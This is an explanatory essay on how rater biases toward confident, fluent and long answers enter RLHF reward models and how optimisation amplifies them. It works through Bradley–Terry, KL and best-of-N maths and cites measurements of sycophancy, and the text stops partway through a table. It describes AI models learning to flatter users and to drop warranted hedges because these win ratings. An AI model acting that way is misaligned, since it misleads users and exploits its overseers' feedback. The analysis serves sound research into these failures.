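# Human Biases in Judging Text Quality and Their Effect on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

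## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's choices between answers. Developers show a person two answers to the same request, record which one the person prefers, and use many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The method works because people can often tell a good answer from a bad one even when they could not have written the good one.

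Relying on people to recognise quality also makes the method vulnerable, because they have to judge from the text in front of them, often within minutes. They can see confident phrasing, fluent prose, length and tidy formatting at a glance, but accuracy can take work to check. If these surface features, or cues, sway people's choices, a model trained on those choices can learn to produce the cues instead of the quality they seem to signal.

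### From one choice to a score

A rater is anyone who compares model answers, whether a paid contractor, an expert or an ordinary user. Suppose a rater reads a question about a drug's side effects, sees answers A and B, and picks A. The rater may also record how strongly they prefer A on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers have often reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training.

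Raters sometimes compare more than two answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. This saves labour, but a single hurried ranking can add as many as 36 comparisons to the data.

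The next step is to fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for each answer. The standard assumption linking those numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, which predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will pick A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small.

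This calculation doesn't record why the rater chose A. If longer answers win most comparisons, the reward model can fit the data by rewarding either length itself or whatever made the longer answers better. If the two always occur together, both ways of scoring fit the data equally well.

### Training the policy

The language model under training is called the policy, because for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. The base policy is the same model before this stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim of training as making the following quantity as large as possible:

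average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the policy and π_base the base policy. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β gives the penalty less weight, so training pushes harder towards high scores. Many other works, including Lambert's book and the InstructGPT paper, multiply the penalty by β instead, so a larger β means less pressure.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take answers written by the new policy, divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. Suppose the base policy opens one answer in a hundred with a certain phrase. Raising that to two in a hundred gives a divergence of only 0.004, while raising it to fifty in a hundred gives 1.6.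 Strengthening a habit that the base policy already has adds much less divergence. For example, going from 30 answers in a hundred to 60 gives about 0.2.

The penalty holds the policy near its starting point because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what raters compared. A policy that strays far from such text can produce nonsense that happens to score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty. But it measures only distance, so it is the same for a move towards better facts and a move towards a more confident tone if both change the probabilities by the same amount.

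Developers can also use the reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers from a language model and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each reward has one best policy under the objective above, so the reward can be rewritten in terms of how much more likely that policy makes an answer than the base policy does. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss used to train the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proposed this method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step. DPO uses the same comparisons, so it does not protect against a bias in them.

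### The raters and their working conditions

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Those who passed a screening test received training, written instructions and access to a chat room where researchers answered their questions. The 19 who replied to an anonymous survey generally thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive.

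The raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, which gave them one less reason to rush. But the researchers usually collected only one judgement per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

The price of preference data gives a rough idea of how long annotators can spend on each comparison. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. At an illustrative wage of twenty dollars an hour, one dollar pays for three minutes of work and ten dollars for half an hour, before the vendor takes its share. Three minutes is enough to read two answers of moderate length, but rarely enough to look up their claims.

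How well a rater can check facts depends on the prompt. About a fifth of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising a given text, where the rater could compare the answer with the material supplied. About 12% were open questions, for which the rater had to rely on memory or look things up. Much of the rest was creative writing and brainstorming, which gave the rater less to check. On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3. Human feedback can evidently improve accuracy where raters can see errors, although InstructGPT had also learned from answers the contractors wrote themselves.

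Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while it was collecting the training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluation. A rater who chose a helpful but slightly inaccurate answer during training may therefore have been following instructions rather than favoring smooth prose.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific, a platform for online studies. They showed raters two answers at a time because they expected five to overload them. As an attention check, they included answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. The raters still agreed much less about factual errors than refusals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement,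 they reached 0.64 on whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.94 on whether it was a refusal. Hosking and colleagues point out that a refusal is easy to spot, while checking facts takes far more effort.

Most of these details date from 2020 to 2023, and commercial practice has since become harder to see. Lambert writes that a typical small contract today costs about half a million dollars and has a professional workforce, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. He knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human comparisons and the methods used to collect them.

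### Noise, bias and taste

Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the summarisation raters 72%. This disagreement may not all be error, because a rater's choice can have three different causes.

One kind of error is random. A tired rater clicks the wrong button, or guesses between two similar answers. Such errors cancel out with enough data. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of five raters is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%. A reward model benefits similarly even with one judgement per comparison, because it fits a single set of scores to many similar pairs.

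When raters share a bias, however, adding more of them can make the majority verdict more consistent but less accurate. Suppose the worse answer sounds so confident that each rater picks the better one only 40% of the time. A majority vote of five raters would then be right 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 only 15%.

Agreement between raters is weak evidence that they judge well. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So most of what a reward model learns is common to different raters. The experiment does not show how much of this is sound judgement and how much is a shared bias toward certain cues.

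Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while comparisons made by AI models are low-noise and high-bias. This is best read as a relative claim, because the same book lists several biases that human comparisons pass on to models, including a liking for long answers, certain formatting and being agreed with. Shapira and colleagues go further and treat any systematic bias in a learned reward as a statistical reflection of the people who supplied the comparisons.

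The remaining possibility is taste. Someone who prefers the clearer of two correct explanations has made no mistake. In the instructions for its final evaluations, OpenAI listed clear language as a mark of helpfulness and rambling as a fault. A model that learns from such choices to write more plainly is doing what its developers wanted.

Researchers can separate bias from random error and taste by testing whether a cue changes raters' choices when quality is held fixed. They can rewrite a single answer so that only the cue changes, for instance by adding "I'm certain that", and see whether more raters choose it. A shift across many raters cannot be random error. If the raters were asked about accuracy, the shift cannot be taste either, because a confident tone does not make a false statement true. If they were asked only which answer they preferred, the result is more ambiguous, and researchers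 must first decide whether the cue is part of the quality that users want.

Holding quality fixed is hard because instructions that change an answer's tone can also change how many errors it contains. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the crowd's judgments with their own. They concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased, but without such a comparison, a real difference in accuracy could be mistaken for rater bias.

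### Where human comparisons remain in use

In 2022, human comparisons were central to turning a raw language model into an assistant. That process now also uses three other sources of reward.

A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, so developers can reward the model for correct ones without human judgments. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, got most of its reinforcement learning this way. Its final stage still combined rewards from these checks with reward models for general preferences, to refine the model for ordinary use.

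AI feedback replaces the rater with a language model that compares the answers. Lambert puts its cost at less than a cent per judgement and reports that academic studies find it performs about as well as human data. Its problems include models' tendency to favour their own answers.

Rubrics, which spread in 2025, give the AI judge a list of criteria for each prompt. They can make a judgement more specific without making it more factual. Lambert reprints a rubric with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Several concern clarity, engaging language and consistent style. Only one mentions accuracy, and it also covers clarity and good organisation.

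Developers still use human comparisons. NVIDIA has trained recent models on both AI feedback and human comparisons bought from Scale AI, and has published some of the human data. *RLBFF* (2025), a project to combine human feedback with checkable rewards, still included a Bradley–Terry model trained on one of those published datasets, HelpSteer3-Preference. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories regard human preference data as a major competitive advantage, but outsiders do not know how much of it goes into the latest models compared with AI feedback.

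Companies also collect comparisons from their own users, as when ChatGPT users choose the better of two replies. They use some of these choices for training and others only to evaluate models. According to Lambert, human preferences today mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. No automatic check exists for these qualities, so a choice based on appearance is likely to go unnoticed.

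## Why quick readers trust confident, fluent and long answers

Much of the psychological evidence on the appeal of a confident manner comes from research on advice. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to judge two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, so when he gave stocks a 70% chance of rising, roughly 70% of them rose. The other was overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

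In one study, two thirds of the students would rather have hired an overconfident financial adviser than a moderate one. The two advisers assessed 24 stocks and were right equally often, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, a Wake Forest University press release about the research. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) add in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the advisers always leaned the same way and that each was right on 18 stocks. If the moderate adviser put the chance of a rise at 65%, the overconfident one put it at 80%.

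The second and third experiments examined the reasons for this preference. In both, students thought the more confident adviser knew more. The third showed that confidence also affected how many correct calls students believed an adviser had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser they preferred. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The third experiment also suggested that the preference was stronger among students who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

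The students' choice may have been less foolish than it looks. Suppose the moderate adviser always says 75%, the overconfident one always says 90%, and both are right on 18 of 24 stocks. The moderate adviser has the better average squared error, a standard score for probability forecasts on which lower is better (0.19 against 0.21), because the overconfident adviser's errors on the six misses are larger. But a student who judges one stock at a time sees the overconfident adviser come closer to the outcome on the other 18.

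### When following the confident speaker makes sense

Thomas and McFadyen described the same rule in a 1995 mathematical model that Price and Stone did not know about. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants. They want to eat together, and they would both prefer the same restaurant if they had tried the two. Ava's sister has tried both, while Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds surer because she knows more, Ben does well to go along with her, even if she gives no reasons.

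Suppose Ava's information points to the better restaurant 90% of the time and Ben can only guess. They choose well 90% of the time if they follow whoever sounds more confident, but only 70% of the time if they toss a coin to decide whose suggestion to follow.

The model assumes that people sound about as sure as their information warrants. Ava has no reason to exaggerate, because she and Ben want the same outcome. Wesson (2005) discusses the model in a doctoral thesis, *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, and explains that exaggeration can also damage speakers' reputations. But this happens only if their listeners eventually find out who was right.

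Pulford and colleagues tested the model on pairs of students who earned most when both chose the right answer. In the first experiment, each student had a composite picture of a crime suspect to match to one of nine photographs. The students could talk but could not see each other's picture. On most trials, one had a good likeness and the other a poor one. Students with the good likeness felt more confident and won their partner over on 61% of these trials, compared with 32% for students with the poor one. In an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, the figures were 86% and 8%.

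A third experiment compared conversation across a table with instant messaging and found no significant difference, so people can evidently convey confidence through written words alone. However, none of the three experiments isolates the effect of a confident manner, because the better-informed students also had better reasons to offer. In the third experiment, they also suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and suggesting first was associated with getting their way.

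The rule is much less useful when the speaker gains by misleading the listener. A used-car dealer may know more about the car than the buyer, but the buyer has good reason to discount the dealer's assurances. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, repeated the shapes task but paid students most when they were right and their partner was wrong. The better-informed student opened with a wrong answer on 6% of trials and initially withheld the right one on 31%. The researchers interpret the withholding as a way of seeming less sure.

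The better-informed students may sometimes have let their partners suggest an answer first out of ordinary hesitation. They did so on 27% of trials even in the 2018 messaging experiment, where nobody gained by misleading a partner. The change in the listeners was clearer. On 13% of trials in the 2025 experiment, the less-informed student rejected a correct opening suggestion and ended up with the wrong answer. People who know that a speaker's interests differ from theirs can be too suspicious as well as too trusting.

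### Whether the listener can see the adviser's record

Confidence can also reduce trust when a speaker turns out to be wrong. As Sah and colleagues recount, Elizabeth Tenney and co-workers gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony and found that an error did far more damage to a confident witness's credibility than to a hesitant one's. This led to the calibration hypothesis, a rival to the confidence heuristic. It holds that people presume a speaker's confidence is justified until they can compare it with the speaker's accuracy. They then trust speakers who are confident when right and unsure when wrong.

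Both hypotheses predict that listeners who know nothing about advisers' accuracy will trust the more confident adviser. The predictions differ once listeners can see how accurate the advisers are. Sah and colleagues therefore varied the adviser's confidence and accuracy separately, then varied how easily listeners could see the accuracy.

In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. A computer then gave them an estimate from a fictional adviser, and they could revise their own. Better estimates improved their chances of winning a $100 prize. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Over the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the correct ten-pound band, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of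 these photographs.

The credibility ratings supported the calibration hypothesis. On a five-point scale, participants rated accurate advisers 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not, but they rated inaccurate advisers 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were not. Sah and colleagues also measured influence by dividing how far participants moved their estimates after hearing the advice by the distance between their first estimate and the adviser's. If a participant first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 160, the adviser would score 0.5. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no significant difference to influence.

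The second study split 377 people into three groups. The first group learned after every photograph whether the adviser had been right, and the second never did. The third could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when each photograph paid at most two. Average influence in each group was as follows:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
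|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, accurate and inaccurate advisers were equally influential, so people were giving weight to confidence that was no guide to accuracy. When people could buy feedback, they did so only about 22% of the time. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Among people who never bought any, confident advisers scored 0.83 for influence and unconfident ones 0.42, but among buyers the scores were almost identical. The comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence, because people chose for themselves whether to buy.

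People's credibility ratings didn't always match their behaviour, so someone can apparently be wary of a confident adviser and still follow the advice. Without feedback, people rated confident advisers only slightly more credible (3.54 against 3.20) but moved much further towards those advisers' estimates. In the group that could buy feedback, confidence had no significant effect on credibility but still affected how far people moved.

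These results don't explain why Price and Stone's students still preferred the overconfident adviser after seeing how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students may have paid little attention to the stocks' performance, because they did not have to make their own forecasts and apparently had no money at stake, and that the 15-percentage-point difference between the advisers may have been too small to make the overconfidence obvious. Feedback seems to protect people only if they use it and the mismatch is large enough to notice.

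### The kinds of uncertainty that people dislike

People dislike some expressions of doubt but not others. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 participants across 11 studies received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice expressed uncertainty. The exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

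In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would take an adviser's forecast over their own. In all but one of the studies they describe, people favoured the adviser's forecast more when it included a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true value), though the difference was not always statistically significant.

One way to reconcile these findings is to separate doubt about one's own knowledge from doubt about the world. An adviser who says they are "not sure" admits a gap in their knowledge, whereas one who gives a 70% chance of rain may sound like someone who has studied the forecast. The title of a 2024 paper, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*, indicates a similar contrast for expressions of certainty. So the effect of a hedge or a strengthener probably depends on its wording, and a result for one phrase may not hold for another.

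Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert. This reversal disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was highly certain. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next.

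In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoyed thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, which seems to contradict this result. But need for cognition measures how much people say they like to think, while the reflection test measures whether they catch a particular kind of mistake. A person can enjoy thinking and still accept the first answer that comes to mind. If that explains the difference, selecting raters who double-check their first impressions would do more to prevent the bias than selecting raters who are interested in difficult questions.

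This counter-evidence mostly concerns forecasts, where everyone knows the outcome is uncertain, but many questions put to a language model have settled answers. A reader may respect an adviser who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow but doubt one who gives a 70% chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Palmeira and Heath's exception for situations of high certainty is consistent with this.

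### Ease of reading

Readers can also mistake the ease of taking in a statement for a sign that it is true. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as if guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true more often, although the colour had nothing to do with whether a statement was true.

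Ten years later, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed what can make a text or idea easier to process, including clear type, simple language and previous exposure. They argued that these have similar effects because people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause. The same feeling can therefore make readers think a statement is more likely to be true, like it more, or feel more confident in their own judgement. When people notice that the feeling has an irrelevant cause, they tend to discount it.

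Trusting a claim because it is easy to read is sometimes reasonable. People read familiar claims more easily than new ones, and a claim they have met many times from independent sources is more likely to be true than one somebody has just invented. Ease is a poor guide when it comes from something else, such as a good typeface or a skilled writer. Language models can write smoothly about things they get wrong, which weakens any connection readers have learned to expect between polished prose and knowledge.

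Impressive vocabulary can make a text less fluent and its author seem less intelligent. In 2006 Oppenheimer published five experiments on needlessly complex writing. In the three that compared simpler and more complex versions of a text, readers judged the author to be less intelligent when the text was more complex, whether the original was good or bad. Another experiment found a similar effect with a hard-to-read font. In the last, the text was hard to read for an obvious but irrelevant reason, and readers overcorrected, judging the author more favourably than they otherwise would have.

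These findings suggest that learned-sounding language does not always win raters over. A short technical term may make an answer seem expert, but a paragraph full of long words is tiring to read. If raters respond as Oppenheimer's readers did, the answers that benefit most will be clear and easy to follow, which makes the bias hard to distinguish from a reasonable preference for good writing.

### The number of arguments

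A longer answer gives the reader more to check, but it can also make the writer seem more knowledgeable. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied a related cue, the number of arguments in a message, in two experiments published in 1984. In the first, students read either three or nine arguments for a proposal, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. Some students believed the proposal would affect them personally, and others believed it would not. The number of arguments mattered more to students who did not expect to be affected, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to those who did.

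In the second experiment, students read three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. Students with little at stake agreed most when they read all six. Students who expected the proposal to affect them agreed no more after reading all six than after reading only the three strong ones.

Petty and Cacioppo explained such results with the elaboration likelihood model. Wesson describes it alongside a similar account by Shelly Chaiken, the heuristic-systematic model. In both, people with the motivation and mental capacity to examine a message respond mainly to its content, while those who lack either rely on cues such as the speaker's style. The same cue can therefore affect one reader much more than another.

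Confident phrasing doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Wesson describes an experiment by Lawrence Hosman and colleagues in which strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but a forceful style had no direct effect. Hosman and colleagues suggested that style works indirectly, by changing what readers think of the speaker. The evidence on length is also limited, because Petty and Cacioppo counted arguments, not words. Their result suggests that an inattentive reader may credit an answer for making six points instead of three, but it doesn't show that padding the same three points would work equally well.

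### Replacing a hard question with an easier one

Readers can substitute a text's confidence, ease of reading or length for a judgement of its accuracy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman discussed this process, called attribute substitution, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*. When a property is hard to assess and a related one comes readily to mind, people judge the easier one instead. Unless they stop to correct the swap, they give that judgement as their answer to the original question.

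A rater asked which of two answers about a drug interaction is more accurate can't tell without training in pharmacology. But they can tell at once which answer sounds surer, reads more smoothly or covers more points. Even a careful, honest rater may then mark that answer as more accurate without noticing that they answered a different question.

Price and Stone's third experiment fits this description well. Both advisers had called the same number of stocks correctly, but the students' estimates shifted with the adviser's confidence. Remembering which adviser sounded surer is easier than remembering a count over 24 stocks. Attribute substitution is an interpretation of such results, not additional evidence for them, but it does predict that a cue should have its greatest effect on the questions a rater finds hardest. A rater who can easily judge accuracy has no need for a substitute.

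### When the cues should mislead raters most

None of these experiments involved people comparing answers from a language model, so applying the results to raters is an inference. Price and Stone's students had the most similar task, since they also said which of two sources they preferred. In Sah and colleagues' studies, each person had a single adviser and mostly revised a numerical estimate. A rater's choice is an explicit judgement, more like the credibility ratings in those studies than the revised estimates, and confidence affected the ratings less. Measuring any bias among raters therefore requires experiments on raters themselves, but the older research can help identify the conditions under which it should be largest.

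A rater with three minutes to judge two answers has less capacity to examine their content, and both theories of persuasion predict that the rater will then rely more on cues such as confidence, fluency and length. A rater who has no personal use for the answer may also rely more on these cues, like the students with nothing at stake in Petty and Cacioppo's experiments. The claim about time pressure rests more on theory than on the advice experiments, none of which compared hurried and unhurried listeners.

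Sah and colleagues' participants penalised confident mistakes when they learned of them, but otherwise followed confident advisers regardless of accuracy. A rater who never finds out whether the chosen answer was correct is like the participants who didn't learn of the mistakes. Raters also can't easily learn how reliable each source is if they see a different pair of unnamed answers each time. Nor can they see in a single answer the variation in confidence that made advisers seem more expert to Palmeira and Heath's participants. Under these conditions, exaggeration doesn't bring the reputational penalty that discourages people from it.

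Raters face a similar problem with facts that they could look up but that take a long time to check. In Wesson's nine experiments, people relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less confident themselves, for instance because the task was difficult. Raters would therefore depend more on an answer's tone when the subject is unfamiliar, which is also when checking takes longest. If they behave like the people who could buy feedback, they will also check confident answers least, and so be more likely to miss an error in a confident answer than the same error in a hesitant one.

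## How optimisation enlarges a small tilt in the ratings

Even a small judgement bias can change how a model writes. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, only one of which contains a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and they pick the unhedged answer 60% of the time. With enough optimisation pressure, a model trained on these choices can stop hedging almost entirely.

Shapira and colleagues explain how optimisation enlarges a small bias in the ratings. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, but most of their mathematics applies to any feature of an answer.

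### The policy that training aims for

RLHF looks for the policy π that makes average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base) as large as possible. For any one prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here y is an answer and r(y) is its reward. Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

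r(y) = (1/β) × [log(π*(y) / π_base(y)) + log Z]

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π is π*.

Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one answer scores higher than another, the odds of producing it rather than the other grow by a factor of exp(β × the difference in reward).

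In the hedging example, the Bradley–Terry model turns a 60% preference into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by 1.5. If the base policy hedges 30% of the time, the best policy hedges as follows:

| β | Odds of an unhedged answer multiplied by | Share of answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 1 | 30% |
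| 1 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 5% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.7% |

The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because 70% of the base policy's answers already had no hedge. Reducing the share of hedged answers from 30% to 0.7% adds only about 0.32 to the KL divergence, and removing hedges altogether would add 0.36.

The result is the same if the reward also depends on other qualities, as long as they are unrelated to hedging. Those qualities multiply the weights of hedged and unhedged answers by the same average factor, which cancels out.

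These values of β are not extreme. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically multiply the KL penalty by 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to a β of 10 to 100. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers. If the base policy produces both equally often, a β of 10 raises the preferred answer's share to 99.9999%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without the penalty, even a 51% majority would make the model always give the preferred answer. Some recent large-scale training omits the penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

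Real models may still shift less than the formula predicts, because it describes the result of training to completion and developers can stop earlier. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a reward model whose scores are half as far apart needs half the β to produce the same change.

### Features that go with high reward

The same formula predicts the change in any measurable feature of the answers. Let g be 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for any other. Shapira and colleagues show that

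average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the base policy's answers. This follows from the formula for π*. The average of g after training is the base policy's average of g × exp(β × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

With β = 1 in the hedging example, unhedged answers have a weight of 1.5 and hedged ones a weight of 1. Z is then 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.35, and the covariance is 0.3 − 0.3 × 1.35 = −0.105. Dividing the covariance by Z gives −0.078, so the share of hedged answers falls from 30% to about 22%.

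Training can make a feature more common even if raters never cared about it. If the base policy's confident answers tend to be better organised, and raters reward good organisation, training will make confident answers more common as well.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar formula, but it uses each answer's rank instead of its exponential weight. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If no two answers tie, the change in average g is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). A larger N puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers.

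Best-of-n sampling uses only the rank of the rewards, so a tiny difference in reward can have a large effect. If 30% of a model's answers were hedged and the reward depended on hedging alone, best-of-4 would return a hedged answer only when all four were hedged, which has a probability of 0.3^4, or 0.8%. That probability would be the same whether raters favoured unhedged answers 60% of the time or 51%.

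In practice, answers also differ in other ways that affect their scores. If these effects were unrelated to hedging and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 would return a hedged answer about 22% of the time. A small tilt therefore matters much less when other differences between answers have a larger effect on their scores.

### When pressure does not enlarge the tilt

Neither method can strengthen a habit that never appears in the base policy's answers. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of the base policy's answers that have it. If the model always corrects a particular misconception, p is zero for agreeing with it, so rewarding agreement has no effect.

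If correcting users earns a higher reward, optimisation makes the model do it more often. The direction of the effect depends on the sign of the covariance, so optimisation can reduce sycophancy on one prompt and increase it on another.

Optimisation does not necessarily amplify a majority preference among raters. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward difference between two kinds of answer equals the average log-odds of raters choosing one over the other. A few lopsided losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins.

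For example, raters might prefer the unhedged answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the unhedged answer contains a glaring mistake and only 1% of raters choose it. Raters pick the unhedged answer in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of picking it is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Very light training would therefore make the model hedge slightly more.

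This exception gives little protection in practice. If all the hedged answers have the same reward, hedging rises only when β is below about 0.1. At β = 1, the share of hedged answers falls from 30% to 24%, because training mostly removes the glaring mistakes and keeps the unhedged answers that raters liked.

Stronger optimisation can also shift a policy from favouring agreement to favouring accuracy. Shapira and colleagues describe this happening when a few corrections earn very high rewards. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores 1, while nine out of ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually clear one, scores 2. If the base policy agrees half the time, agreement rises to 62% at β = 1 but falls to 33% at β = 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, but at high β the highest-scoring answers, which here are corrections, have more influence than the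 average.

### Measurements of a tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested their analysis on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the answers.

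On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, and stronger optimisation should reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

To check this, the researchers divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with users more often on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less often on the others. A related model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than its predecessor.

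The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about human raters, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The two sets of instructions may have changed more than whether the answer agreed. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have sounded more assertive or hedged less, and they did not control for length. Some of the apparent reward for agreement may therefore have been due to tone.

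Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the tilt in the human comparisons themselves, using three datasets: HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic hired crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote; and Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries. They used an AI grader to rate how far each answer endorsed the user's claims.

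| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
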